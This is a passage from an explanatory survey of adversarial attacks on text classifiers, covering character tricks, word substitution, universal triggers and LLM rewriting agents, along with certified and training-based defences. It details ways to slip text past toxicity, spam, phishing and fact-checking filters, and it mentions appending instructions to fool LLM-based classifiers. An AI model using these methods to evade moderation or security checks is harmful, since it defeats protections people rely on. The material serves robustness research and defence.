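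Readers also cope well with altered letters, such as "!d10t" for "idiot". Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, asked six people to restore English sentences in which a program had replaced characters with look-alikes. Even when the program replaced each character with 80% probability, participants got at least 93% of characters right on average. All six were university staff or students with native or near-native English, and they were asked to decipher the text, so casual readers might do somewhat worse.

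A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker faces stricter requirements. The essay must keep its argument, contain few grammatical errors and look to the teacher like the student's own work. But the student has no reason to keep the edit distance small, because the checker looks for shared wording and changing more words makes a match less likely. An experiment that allowed only three changed words per sentence would be weak evidence about this attacker.

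Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from such goals. They think much work on text mixes security with other purposes, such as explaining models or generating extra training data, and produces methods that real attackers would not use. They collected security-related datasets, called Advbench, for testing attacks and defences.

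### Tokenization as a weakness of its own

A person reads the shapes on a screen, while a classifier receives tokens made from the stored characters. An attacker can change the tokens greatly while the text looks almost or exactly the same to a reader.

A misspelling can hide a word from a classifier with a fixed vocabulary of whole words. If someone changes "chair" to "chbir", the program replaces it with a general "unknown" token. Newer models split rare words into fragments instead. "Discount" might be a single token, while "disc0unt" becomes "disc", "0" and "unt". The classifier then can't use the embedding it learned for "discount" and has to work from the three pieces.

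Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, are harder to notice. Computers store the Latin "a" as the number 97 and the identical-looking Cyrillic "а" as 1072. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) typed "paypal" into Google Translate with a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one, and the Russian translation was "папа" ("father").

A model is unlikely to learn that such characters look alike. Eger and colleagues trained a language model with a separate embedding for each of 30,000 characters. Apart from a few common cases, the characters with the closest embeddings did not look alike.

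Invisible characters can be added to a text without changing how it looks on the screen. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 of them. An invisible character placed between two words usually adds an unknown token, and one placed inside a word can also split it into shorter words. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used invisible characters and homoglyphs to attack systems that check factual claims, and found that the attack often hid the most important words from these systems, such as names and main verbs.

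Boucher and colleagues describe two more tricks that use control characters. One displays the stored characters in a different order, so a reader sees account number 1234 while the model receives 4321. The other adds letters followed by backspaces, which remove the letters from the screen but not from the model's input.

Some attacks change a text's stored characters without changing how it looks. They are an exception to the claim by Morris and colleagues (2020) that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, which holds when the words differ. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that a phishing campaign had already exploited this in late 2018 by putting invisible characters into malicious links to evade the security checks in Microsoft's Office 365.

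Whether a change stays invisible depends on the software that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and only 130 had no visible effect. The altered characters also have to reach the recipient unchanged. When Salman and colleagues sent test messages between phones, invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on Android and iPhone, but the reordering trick failed because the messaging app corrupted the control character before sending.

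Models split text into tokens in different ways, so an edit that breaks up a keyword for one model may leave it recognisable to another. Salman and colleagues cite evidence that whether an attack transfers between text models depends more on their tokenization than on their architecture or size.

Changing a text's tokens doesn't guarantee that a classifier will change its label. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) added look-alike digits, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase to a few spam messages, and their classifier still labelled them all as spam. Projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of their MNIST image classifier from 98.63% to 0.41%. This does not show that text classifiers are safer, because the message edits were fixed in advance, while the image attack used the classifier's gradients to search for errors.

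### Images and text compared

RobustBench can rank defences for images because everyone uses the same norm, limit and attacks. Roth and colleagues found no such agreement for text, where each study sets its own threat model, permitted edits and constraints. This makes success rates from different studies hard to compare, since an attack can look stronger only because its constraints are looser. TextAttack, a software library, helps by letting researchers combine any search method with any set of constraints, but they still have to choose the constraints.

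| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Pixel values that can change in tiny steps | Sequences of separate tokens |
| Distance | ℓp norm | Edit distance, or similarity of word or sentence embeddings |
| Validity | Nearly every image in a small ball keeps its label | Each change may affect meaning, grammar or label |
| Search | Follow the gradient, then project back into the ball | Try combinations of edits, sometimes using gradients to rank them |
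| Certificates | Cover every image within a radius | Cover a defined set of edits, or test every version if there are few |
| Standard benchmark | RobustBench, with AutoAttack | None as widely accepted; Advbench supplies datasets and TextAttack supplies tools |

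## How attacks on text classifiers are computed

An attack on a text classifier has four parts. The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for example by testing whether the label is wrong. The transformation produces candidate texts, perhaps by swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms. The constraints reject candidates that change the text too much, and the search method determines which candidates to try and which to keep. The TextAttack library builds attacks from these parts. Hummel and colleagues note that it also supports adversarial training.

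Morris and colleagues point out that new attacks often changed the search method and the constraints at once, which made it hard to tell which change had caused an improvement.

### HotFlip

HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) is a white-box attack designed mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. Its basic transformation, a flip, replaces one character with another. Testing every flip would be slow because each needs its own forward pass through the network, and a text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 96 has 200 × 95 = 19,000 possible flips.

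HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every flip from one gradient. The input at each position is a one-hot vector, and replacing character a with character b changes two of its numbers. The entry for a falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. If the loss J is roughly linear, it rises by

gain(a → b) ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the two entries at that position. One forward and one backward pass give all the partial derivatives, and the attacker picks the flip with the largest difference.

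Suppose the attacker considers changing the last letter of "mood", and the partial derivatives of the loss are 0.2 for "d", 1.5 for "P" and 1.7 for "n". Changing "d" to "n" should raise the loss by about 1.5, and changing it to "P" by about 1.3. However, HotFlip allows a flip only if the result is not a word in the vocabulary, because a real word is more likely to change the meaning. This rules out "moon", so the attacker chooses "mooP". An insertion or deletion shifts the rest of the word, so HotFlip treats it as a series of flips and scales down the total gain so that it is comparable with a single flip's.

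One flip is often not enough, and the best first flip may not be part of the best combination. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts, say ten. At each step, it computes a new gradient for each text, extends the texts by one more flip and keeps the best ten results. The score of a series of flips is the sum of their estimated gains. A search for up to 20 flips with a beam of ten takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

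*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the search helps against a classifier of toxic comments. Changing the label took an average of 56 random flips, 13.8 flips using HotFlip with a beam of one, and 4.6 with a beam of five. The wider beam mainly helped with comments that consisted largely of repeated profanities. On the other 85% of comments, HotFlip needed 2.24 flips with a beam of one and 2.18 with a beam of five. A slower version, which used the gradient to shortlist flips and then ran the network on them, needed an average of 3.2 flips over all comments. The gradient estimate is therefore useful but misses some of the best flips.

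Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a dataset of news items in four classes. Using only flips, the attack had a success rate of 98.16% against their undefended classifier. In a separate test that also allowed insertions and deletions, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about 8 in a text of 200, to produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. Even when the confidence had to be at least 90%, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts.

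Changes that had fooled the classifier hardly affected people's accuracy. Crowd workers sorted 600 news items, half of them modified in this way, into the four classes. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unmodified items and 85.71% on the modified ones.

A classifier that reads characters computes a vector for any string, even one that is not a word, and a single edit can move this vector a long way. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words with vectors closest to that of "loral" included "moral" and "coral" but not "local".

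HotFlip can swap whole words with the same formula, but whole-word swaps are more likely to change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required each word and its replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech. They also excluded very common words such as "the", and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these constraints, one or two swaps produced adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, a negative review called the film's title "a good name" for such an obscure film, and changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive.

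### Character attacks without gradients

Gil and colleagues adapted HotFlip for attackers who have no access to the target's gradients. They ran HotFlip on their own toxicity classifier, recorded every flip, and trained a second network to predict which character HotFlip would change and which character would replace it. This network produced attacks 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip.

They then used the attack on Perspective, a Google service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. The attack needed no feedback from Perspective, because it stopped when it had fooled their own classifier. On 136 toxic comments, an average of five flips lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments were no longer above the threshold for "toxic", though some of these moved only to "uncertain". In a test with a similar version of the attack, annotators still judged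 87.6% of the altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unmodified ones.

An attacker who can send many queries can try typing errors. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, tested an attack that adds, deletes or swaps letters or replaces them with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. It fooled BERT on 50% of film reviews and XLNet, another pre-trained network, on 90%. It altered fewer than two words per review on average, for example changing "without" to "wlthout", but took more than 350 queries. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of ten, so the study probably used few test reviews.

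Arabic writers usually leave out diacritics, the small marks that indicate short vowels, so an attacker can alter a text by adding them. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested this attack on five models that they had trained to classify the sentiment of tweets, using training tweets without diacritics. Adding diacritics lowered some models' accuracy by 92%. The attack can also change the meaning of the text, since a different vowel can turn one Arabic word into another.

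### Universal triggers

These attacks compute new changes for every text, but a universal trigger is a single short string of tokens that makes a classifier mislabel many texts, much as a universal perturbation does with images. To find one, the attacker adds a few placeholder tokens to a batch of texts with the same label and averages the gradient over the batch. The attacker then uses HotFlip's formula to choose the replacement tokens that should raise the average loss most, and repeats the process until the loss stops rising. The attacker can then add the trigger to new texts without further computation or queries. Researchers later used this kind of token search to attack chat models.

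Universal triggers resemble the good-word attacks on spam filters. In a linear filter, an added word shifts the score by the same amount in every message, so each of Lowd and Meek's good words worked as a small universal trigger. In neural networks, misleading cues in the training data can have a similar effect. For example, "nobody" is a natural candidate trigger against a classifier trained on SNLI, because crowd workers often used it when writing contradictions.

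A trigger usually has nothing to do with the text around it, so a reader may notice it. Replacing one word of the original text is less conspicuous. Xu's 2023 thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, describes an attack that replaces a single word with one that is especially effective at changing labels. The attack succeeded about as often as attacks that replace several words, with much less computation.

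### TextFooler

A black-box attacker who sees the probability of each label can measure a word's influence by removing it. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, uses this method to decide which words to replace:

1. Delete each word in turn and query the classifier. The word's importance is the resulting fall in the correct label's probability. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability.
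2. Rank the words by importance, leaving out very common words such as "the".
3. Take the most important word and find up to 50 words with similar counter-fitted embeddings.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.
5. Try each remaining candidate in the text and query the classifier. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
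6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

Suppose a classifier gives "A great film with a clever plot" a 95% probability of being positive. Without "great" the probability is 60%, without "clever" it is 80%, and without "plot" it is 94%. TextFooler starts with "great", which has the highest importance because removing it lowers the probability by 0.35. If "grand" lowers the probability to 70% and no other candidate lowers it further, TextFooler keeps "grand" and moves on to "clever". If "crafty" then lowers the probability to 45%, the label changes to negative and the attack ends with "A grand film with a crafty plot".

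Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The results for BERT were:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
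| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older networks did even worse. TextFooler reduced one network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to 0% by changing only 3.5% of the words.

The ranking in the first two steps is essential. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%. The altered texts did not transfer well between networks, at least on long reviews. Two other networks correctly classified about 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT.

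TextFooler reduced the fake-news classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%. It could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but making it label a fake article as real was much harder. Someone who wants to spread a fake story needs the classifier to label it as real, so the fall in accuracy exaggerates the danger from that attacker.

Jin and colleagues also had human judges check 100 MR reviews that had been altered to fool an older network. The judges' labels for the original and altered reviews agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity was 0.91 on a scale from 0 ("dissimilar") to 1 ("similar"). But Jin and colleagues also mention some bad substitutions, such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaced "shows".

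### The re-test of 2020

Morris and colleagues tested whether such altered texts meet the constraints that their designers claimed. They examined TextFooler and a genetic attack from 2018, which also replaces words with synonyms. People rated how well the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the required 4.

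In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, which is arguably the correct label for the altered text.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found new errors in 38% of the altered texts (50% of TextFooler's and 32% of the genetic attack's). Many were mistakes that people seldom make. For example, "a" came before a plural noun 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the altered ones, as in "a grates, lanky flick". People shown a mixture of original and altered MR reviews could tell which were which 69.2% of the time.

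These findings seem to contradict Jin and colleagues' ratings, but Jin and colleagues asked whether the texts were similar, a wording that Morris and colleagues advise against. The 92% agreement on labels may well be right, because a review can keep its sentiment while losing much of its meaning. That agreement matters most for the claim that the classifier made a mistake, while the lower ratings undermine the further claim that the two texts say the same thing.

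Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but applied the stricter similarity thresholds that they had derived from human judgements, and allowed no new errors according to LanguageTool. For swapped words, the minimum similarity rose to 0.9 from 0.5, or from 0.7 by Jin and colleagues' account. Against BERT, the results of this new attack, TFAdjusted, were:

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
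|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

MNLI, like SNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, mostly because of the stricter limit on word similarity. TFAdjusted succeeded on 52.9% of MR reviews when that limit was removed, compared with 11.6% when the grammar check was removed instead.

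The low success rates show that BERT withstood this particular search for close synonyms fairly well, but the search could have missed many adversarial texts. Automatic thresholds strict enough to reject most bad substitutions will also reject some good ones. An attacker might also rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping words, and a spammer could ignore the grammar check.

### Substitutes that fit the context

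Counter-fitted embeddings give the same list of substitutes for a word in every sentence. BERT-Attack (2020) instead gets candidates that fit the sentence from BERT, a model pre-trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. Two related attacks, BAE and CLARE, can also insert words, and CLARE can merge neighbouring ones.

Vitorino and colleagues found that BERT-Attack fooled BERT on 100% of their film reviews and RoBERTa on 80%. It changed about three words per review and needed roughly 100 to 135 queries for these two models, far fewer than the attack that used typing errors. These rates are also imprecise because there were few reviews.

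Language models propose replacement words that fit the context, but these words can change the meaning of the sentence, so attacks that use them need a separate constraint on meaning. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives an example in which BAE altered a review that praised a film's "passion, melodrama, sorrow", replacing "melodrama" with "shame" and "sorrow" with "humor".

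Researchers still use these attacks to test new classifiers. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attacks on websites from the text of web requests. Its accuracy stayed between 63.23% and 83.92% under TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE and a white-box attack, which was the most effective of the five. But changing words in a web request may stop the request from working, and none of the similarity scores used in the test can show that it still works. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also used synonym substitution against ranking models, which order search results.

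### Genetic search

TextFooler is greedy, so after replacing a word it does not undo the change, even if a later replacement makes it unnecessary. A genetic algorithm keeps many altered versions of the text and combines them.

Singh and colleagues' attack, GAversary, stores each version as a list of replacements. For the text "green grapes are very tasty", one version might replace "grapes" with "apples", and another might replace "very" with "highly". The attack works in rounds:

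1. Query the classifier with every version and calculate how close each one is to getting a wrong label.
2. Choose pairs of versions, with a preference for those closest to a wrong label.
3. Combine each pair by copying each replacement with a probability of 50%. This could produce "green apples are highly tasty".
4. Pick a random word in each new version and replace it with the candidate that moves the classifier's output furthest towards a wrong label.
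5. Stop when a version gets a wrong label or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

On MR, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5%. An older convolutional network's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 5.8% under GAversary and to 27.6% under BAE. On AG's News, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

Against BERT on MR, GAversary also altered more of the words than BAE (20.7% against 13.7%) and used more queries (133 against 63). GAversary has no constraint on parts of speech or sentence similarity, and it sometimes replaced "the" with "per". The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the genetic search and how much from the looser constraints. Singh and colleagues did not report human ratings.

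Morris and colleagues separated the effect of the search method from that of the constraints for the genetic attack of 2018. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler, which uses greedy search, succeeded more often than that attack, by 99.7% to 97.0% on IMDB and by 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI, which suggested that greedy search was better. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints, genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews and greedy search on 91.1%. With TFAdjusted's stricter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The constraints therefore affected the success rate far more than the search method did. Under the looser constraints, genetic search took an average of 3,226 queries, compared with 77 for greedy search.

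### Attacks that use only the label

Many services return only a label, not probabilities. An attacker then learns little from deleting a single word, because the label usually stays the same. Most label-only attacks on text therefore resemble the Boundary Attack on images. The attacker replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, restores as many of the original words as possible while keeping the wrong label, and then looks for closer synonyms for the rest.

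Earlier attacks of this kind usually settled one word position before moving to the next, which could exclude good combinations. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes random replacements at any of the changed positions, including those it has already revised. It is more likely to accept a replacement if the new text is fluent and close to the original, and if changes at that position have often produced a wrong label before. It queries the classifier only about the replacements it accepts.

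With 50 queries per MR review, LBA fooled BERT 90.7% of the time and changed 14.0% of the words. Earlier label-only attacks succeeded equally often, because they started in the same way, but they changed at least 21.6% of the words. Although TextFooler had access to probabilities, it succeeded on only 13.7% of the reviews with the same limit, probably in part because it uses so many queries to rank words.

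Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label some of the texts altered with a larger query budget. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR reviews. In the other MR reviews, the attack may have changed the sentiment or made it unclear. If those reviews do not count as successes, the success rate at that budget falls from 93.6% to about 66%.

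*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead of a heavily altered one. It first looks for a small set of "pivot" words that keep the label stable even when the attack hides other words at random. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the pivot words were "great" and "character". To save queries, the attack tests the most promising sets more often than the others. It then replaces the pivot words with synonyms. With 100 queries, it fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR reviews and 9.7% of the longer Yelp reviews.

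The two studies' success rates are not directly comparable, so these figures do not show that LBA is twice as effective. Both studies ran an older label-only attack, LeapAttack, against BERT on MR with 100 queries. It succeeded 93.6% of the time in Guo and colleagues' test, where it changed 17.0% of the words, and 37.6% of the time in Liang and colleagues' test, where it changed only 5.0%. A stricter limit on the number of changed words in Liang and colleagues' test probably explains most of the gap.

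### Rewriting by language-model agents

An attack that uses a language model to rewrite whole sentences has far more options than one that swaps single words. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by two agents based on GPT-4o on systems that search for evidence about a claim and label it true or false. One agent rewrites the claim. Automatic checks then test whether the rewrite is coherent and keeps the original meaning, and the target system labels it. If the attempt fails, the second agent uses the earlier attempts to revise the first agent's instructions. The attack stops after ten attempts.

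On a sample of 500 political claims, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time against a system called Verifact, 30.4% against one called ICL and 20.0% against Perplexity's commercial search model. When the first agent's instructions were kept fixed, the success rates were 35.9%, 20.1% and 14.6%, so most of the success came from the rewriting itself. The attack cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim.

The attack success rate reached 97.0% against ClaimBuster, an older system that finds evidence by matching words. But Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough info" as an error, so this figure includes cases in which ClaimBuster gave no verdict.

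TextFooler, CLARE and two other older attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the three modern systems. The comparison favours the agents, which received feedback from the targets themselves. The older attacks need probabilities, which the targets do not provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a substitute model and then tested the resulting texts on the targets.

The rewrites also may not all have kept the meaning of the claims. They were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and often added words such as "might" and "reportedly". A false claim that crime has doubled may become true if "reportedly" is added. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and did one of the checks on their meaning. People helped set the thresholds for two other checks, but nobody rated the successful rewrites, so some of the apparent errors may be correct verdicts on claims whose meaning had changed.

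### Large language models as classifiers

Large language models can classify texts without training on labelled examples. In this "zero-shot" use, a prompt describes the task and labels, and the model answers with a label. Word substitution works against these classifiers too. Guo and colleagues allowed 50 queries per MR review and 200 per Yelp review, while Liang and colleagues allowed 100 for both.

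| Model | Attack | Success, MR | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | LBA | 89.6% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | LBA | 96.6% | 74.7% |
| A version of GPT-4o mini | LBA | 71.7% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | PivotAttack | 62.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, zero-shot | PivotAttack | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned | PivotAttack | 32.1% | 3.9% |

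The GPT-4o mini version was harder to fool than the other two models that Guo and colleagues tested, and the attack had to change more of the words in its input, about a fifth. The two Qwen2.5 rows have the same model and attack, so they show the effect of fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate on both datasets, and more on the long Yelp reviews. All these models are small or well behind the best models of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

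When the classifier is a language model, the attacker can also ask it how confident it is, which is information an ordinary label-only service would not give. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses the answer in place of a probability to choose the next substitution. In one example, two substitutions changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from positive to negative. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several language models together to write adversarial texts for zero-shot classifiers.

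A zero-shot classifier follows written instructions, so an attacker can add instructions to a text without changing the original words. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) appended such instructions to texts for sentiment classification. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 47.5%, while the older GPT-4o's fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%.

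## Defences for text classifiers

Every defence for text starts from a set of edits, such as swapping letters or replacing words with listed synonyms, and may do nothing against edits outside that set. Developers can train a classifier on edited texts, prove that certain edits cannot change its output, or classify many randomly altered copies of a text and choose the most common label. They can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect or repair altered texts before classifying them.

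### Adversarial training on edits and embeddings

Adversarial training works for text much as it does for images, but a strong text attack may need hundreds of queries per text, which is slow when the training set has 120,000 news items. One shortcut is to train on real edits from a weaker, faster attack. Another is to perturb the embeddings, which takes only a gradient step, although the resulting embeddings don't correspond to any text.

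Ebrahimi and colleagues compared these shortcuts on their news classifier. In one version, they used HotFlip to change 20% of the characters in each training text, choosing all the flips from a single gradient to save time. In another, they added adversarial noise to the character embeddings, and in a third, they used flips found by trying random characters. They then attacked every classifier with HotFlip's full beam search, again using only flips.

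| Training | Error on unmodified texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Flips found by random trial | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Flips chosen by HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on unrealistic examples made with embedding noise raised robust accuracy from below 2% to about 12%, while training on real flips raised it to about 30%. Training on flips also slightly improved clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it for images. The classifier still failed on most attacked texts, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute mainly to the beam search being stronger than the attack used in training. The test used the same kind of edit as the training, so it does not show whether the classifier would withstand insertions or synonyms.

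Changes to embeddings seem to work better when they stay close to real substitutes. ASCC trains on points in the region spanned by the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) compared it with ATFL, which trains on real altered texts. They used two types of network that predate BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and a BiLSTM, which reads text word by word in both directions. The test attack, PWWS, replaces influential words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet.

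On IMDB film reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy under attack was 0.2% with ordinary training, 72.2% with ATFL and 74.2% with ASCC. The CNN also did better with ASCC on IMDB (74.0% against 63.6%), but it did better with ATFL on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics (62.5% against 58.4%). Neither method was consistently better, so training examples that lie between real texts but match none of them can be about as useful as real ones. This matters because realistic examples can take a lot of computation to produce, as they did in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment.

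### Interval bound propagation

Adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust, and most texts have too many permitted versions to test one by one. Interval bound propagation, which Jia, Liang and colleagues applied to word substitutions in 2019, covers all of them in one calculation. It encloses the embeddings of a word and its permitted substitutes in a box, then bounds the values that each layer can produce from points in that box.

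Take a one-word review, "good", with "decent" as the only permitted substitute. As in the earlier example, their embeddings are (1.0, 0.0) and (0.6, 0.5). The smallest box that contains both runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in the first number and from 0.0 to 0.5 in the second. Its centre μ is (0.8, 0.25) and its radius r is (0.2, 0.25). A layer that computes Wx + b turns this box into one with

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

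where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because a negative weight widens the range just as much as a positive one.

Suppose the layer computes the scores of two labels:

positive = 2x₁ + x₂,
negative = −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5.

The positive score has a centre of 1.85 and a radius of 2 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.65, so it lies between 1.20 and 2.50. The negative score has a centre of −0.05 and a radius of 0.45, so it lies between −0.50 and 0.40. The lowest possible positive score is above the highest possible negative score, which proves that the substitution cannot change the label. With more than two labels, the correct label's lowest score must exceed the highest score of every other label.

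In a deep network, the calculation repeats for each layer. Between layers, applying a non-decreasing activation function, such as tanh, to the two ends of each interval gives the ends of the next one. Each word in a longer text has its own box, so the proof covers all combinations of substitutes, however many words the attacker replaces.

The method may fail to certify a text that is robust. Suppose the list also allows "great", with the embedding (1.4, −0.9). The larger box gives a positive score between 0.30 and 3.30 and a negative score between −1.80 and 0.40. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails, even though the positive score is at least 1.3 higher than the negative one for each of the three words. This happens because the proof compares the lowest positive score, at one corner of the box, (0.6, −0.9), with the highest negative score, at another corner, (0.6, 0.5).

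This looseness tends to grow from layer to layer, so developers train the network to keep its ranges narrow. This training can greatly reduce clean accuracy. In Bouri and colleagues' comparison, the BiLSTM's clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers. Its accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack was 67.5%, lower than with either ATFL or ASCC, neither of which provides a proof.

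### Limits on slope and curvature

Bouri and colleagues' own method, S-GBT, limits how sharply a network can respond to changes in the embeddings. Let δⱼ be the change in the j-th number of the input, Mⱼ an upper limit on the score's slope in that direction, and Tⱼₖ an upper limit on its curvature. The score then changes by at most

Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

S-GBT adds M and T to the training loss, so training makes both smaller. An earlier method, GBM, uses only M. Mⱼ already limits the slope everywhere between the original and the altered text, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself, and adding the second can only loosen it. This formula therefore does not support Bouri and colleagues' claim that the curvature term gives tighter certificates, although penalising curvature may still make training more effective.

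The abstract reports an improvement of up to 23.4% in "certified robust accuracy". The experiments actually measured accuracy under three attacks, which is not a certificate. The test also covered only texts that each classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so the figures leave out any loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying the two accuracies gives an estimate of robust accuracy over all texts. For PWWS, with up to eight permitted substitutes per word in the defence's own setting, the results are:

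| Dataset and network | GBM: clean / attacked / product | S-GBT: clean / attacked / product |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% / 76.3% / 69% | 79.4% / 80.3% / 64% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% / 76.8% / 69% | 88.4% / 86.1% / 76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.8% / 66.2% / 48% | 63.3% / 88.6% / 56% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 73.0% / 67.0% / 49% | 66.4% / 88.0% / 58% |

S-GBT is still ahead by seven to ten percentage points in three of the four cases, but it is behind GBM for the CNN on IMDB. The method also depends on the network's design. In a CNN with max-pooling and the common ReLU activation function, the curvature is zero almost everywhere, so the extra penalty has nothing to reduce.

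### Voting on randomly altered copies

Randomized smoothing also works for text, but it needs a different kind of noise from the Gaussian used for images. The choice of noise determines what the certificate covers. SAFER, from 2020, replaces words with random synonyms. Its certificate can cover any number of replaced words if every replacement comes from its synonym table. RanMASK, from 2021, hides random words behind a mask token, and its certificate covers a limited number of words replaced by any other words. Text-CRS, from 2024, has separate certificates for substituting synonyms, reordering words, inserting words and deleting words.

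The proof for masking is simple. Suppose a text has 20 words, and each copy keeps four of them and masks the rest. If the attacker replaces two words, the chance that both are masked in a given copy is

(16 × 15) / (20 × 19) = 63%.

A copy that contains none of the replaced words is the same with or without the attack, so the classifier gives it the same label. The attack can affect at most 37% of copies. If the classifier originally gave 90% of copies the correct label, at least 53% keep it, and the correct label still wins the majority vote. With three replaced words, the attack may affect 51% of copies, so the correct label is no longer guaranteed to win.

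This calculation also shows why most of the words in each copy have to be masked. If each copy kept ten of the 20 words, replacing a single word could affect half of the copies and turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. The classifier therefore has to recognise the topic or sentiment from a small part of the text.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied smoothing to a large language model, GPT-3.5, through its public interface. They first ask a language model which words matter most and discard the others. They then replace random words with synonyms instead of masks, group the resulting texts by meaning and count only the votes from the largest group. They tested 2,000 examples from each dataset, with 1,000 altered copies of each. The average certified radius, which is the number of words that an attacker may replace, was:

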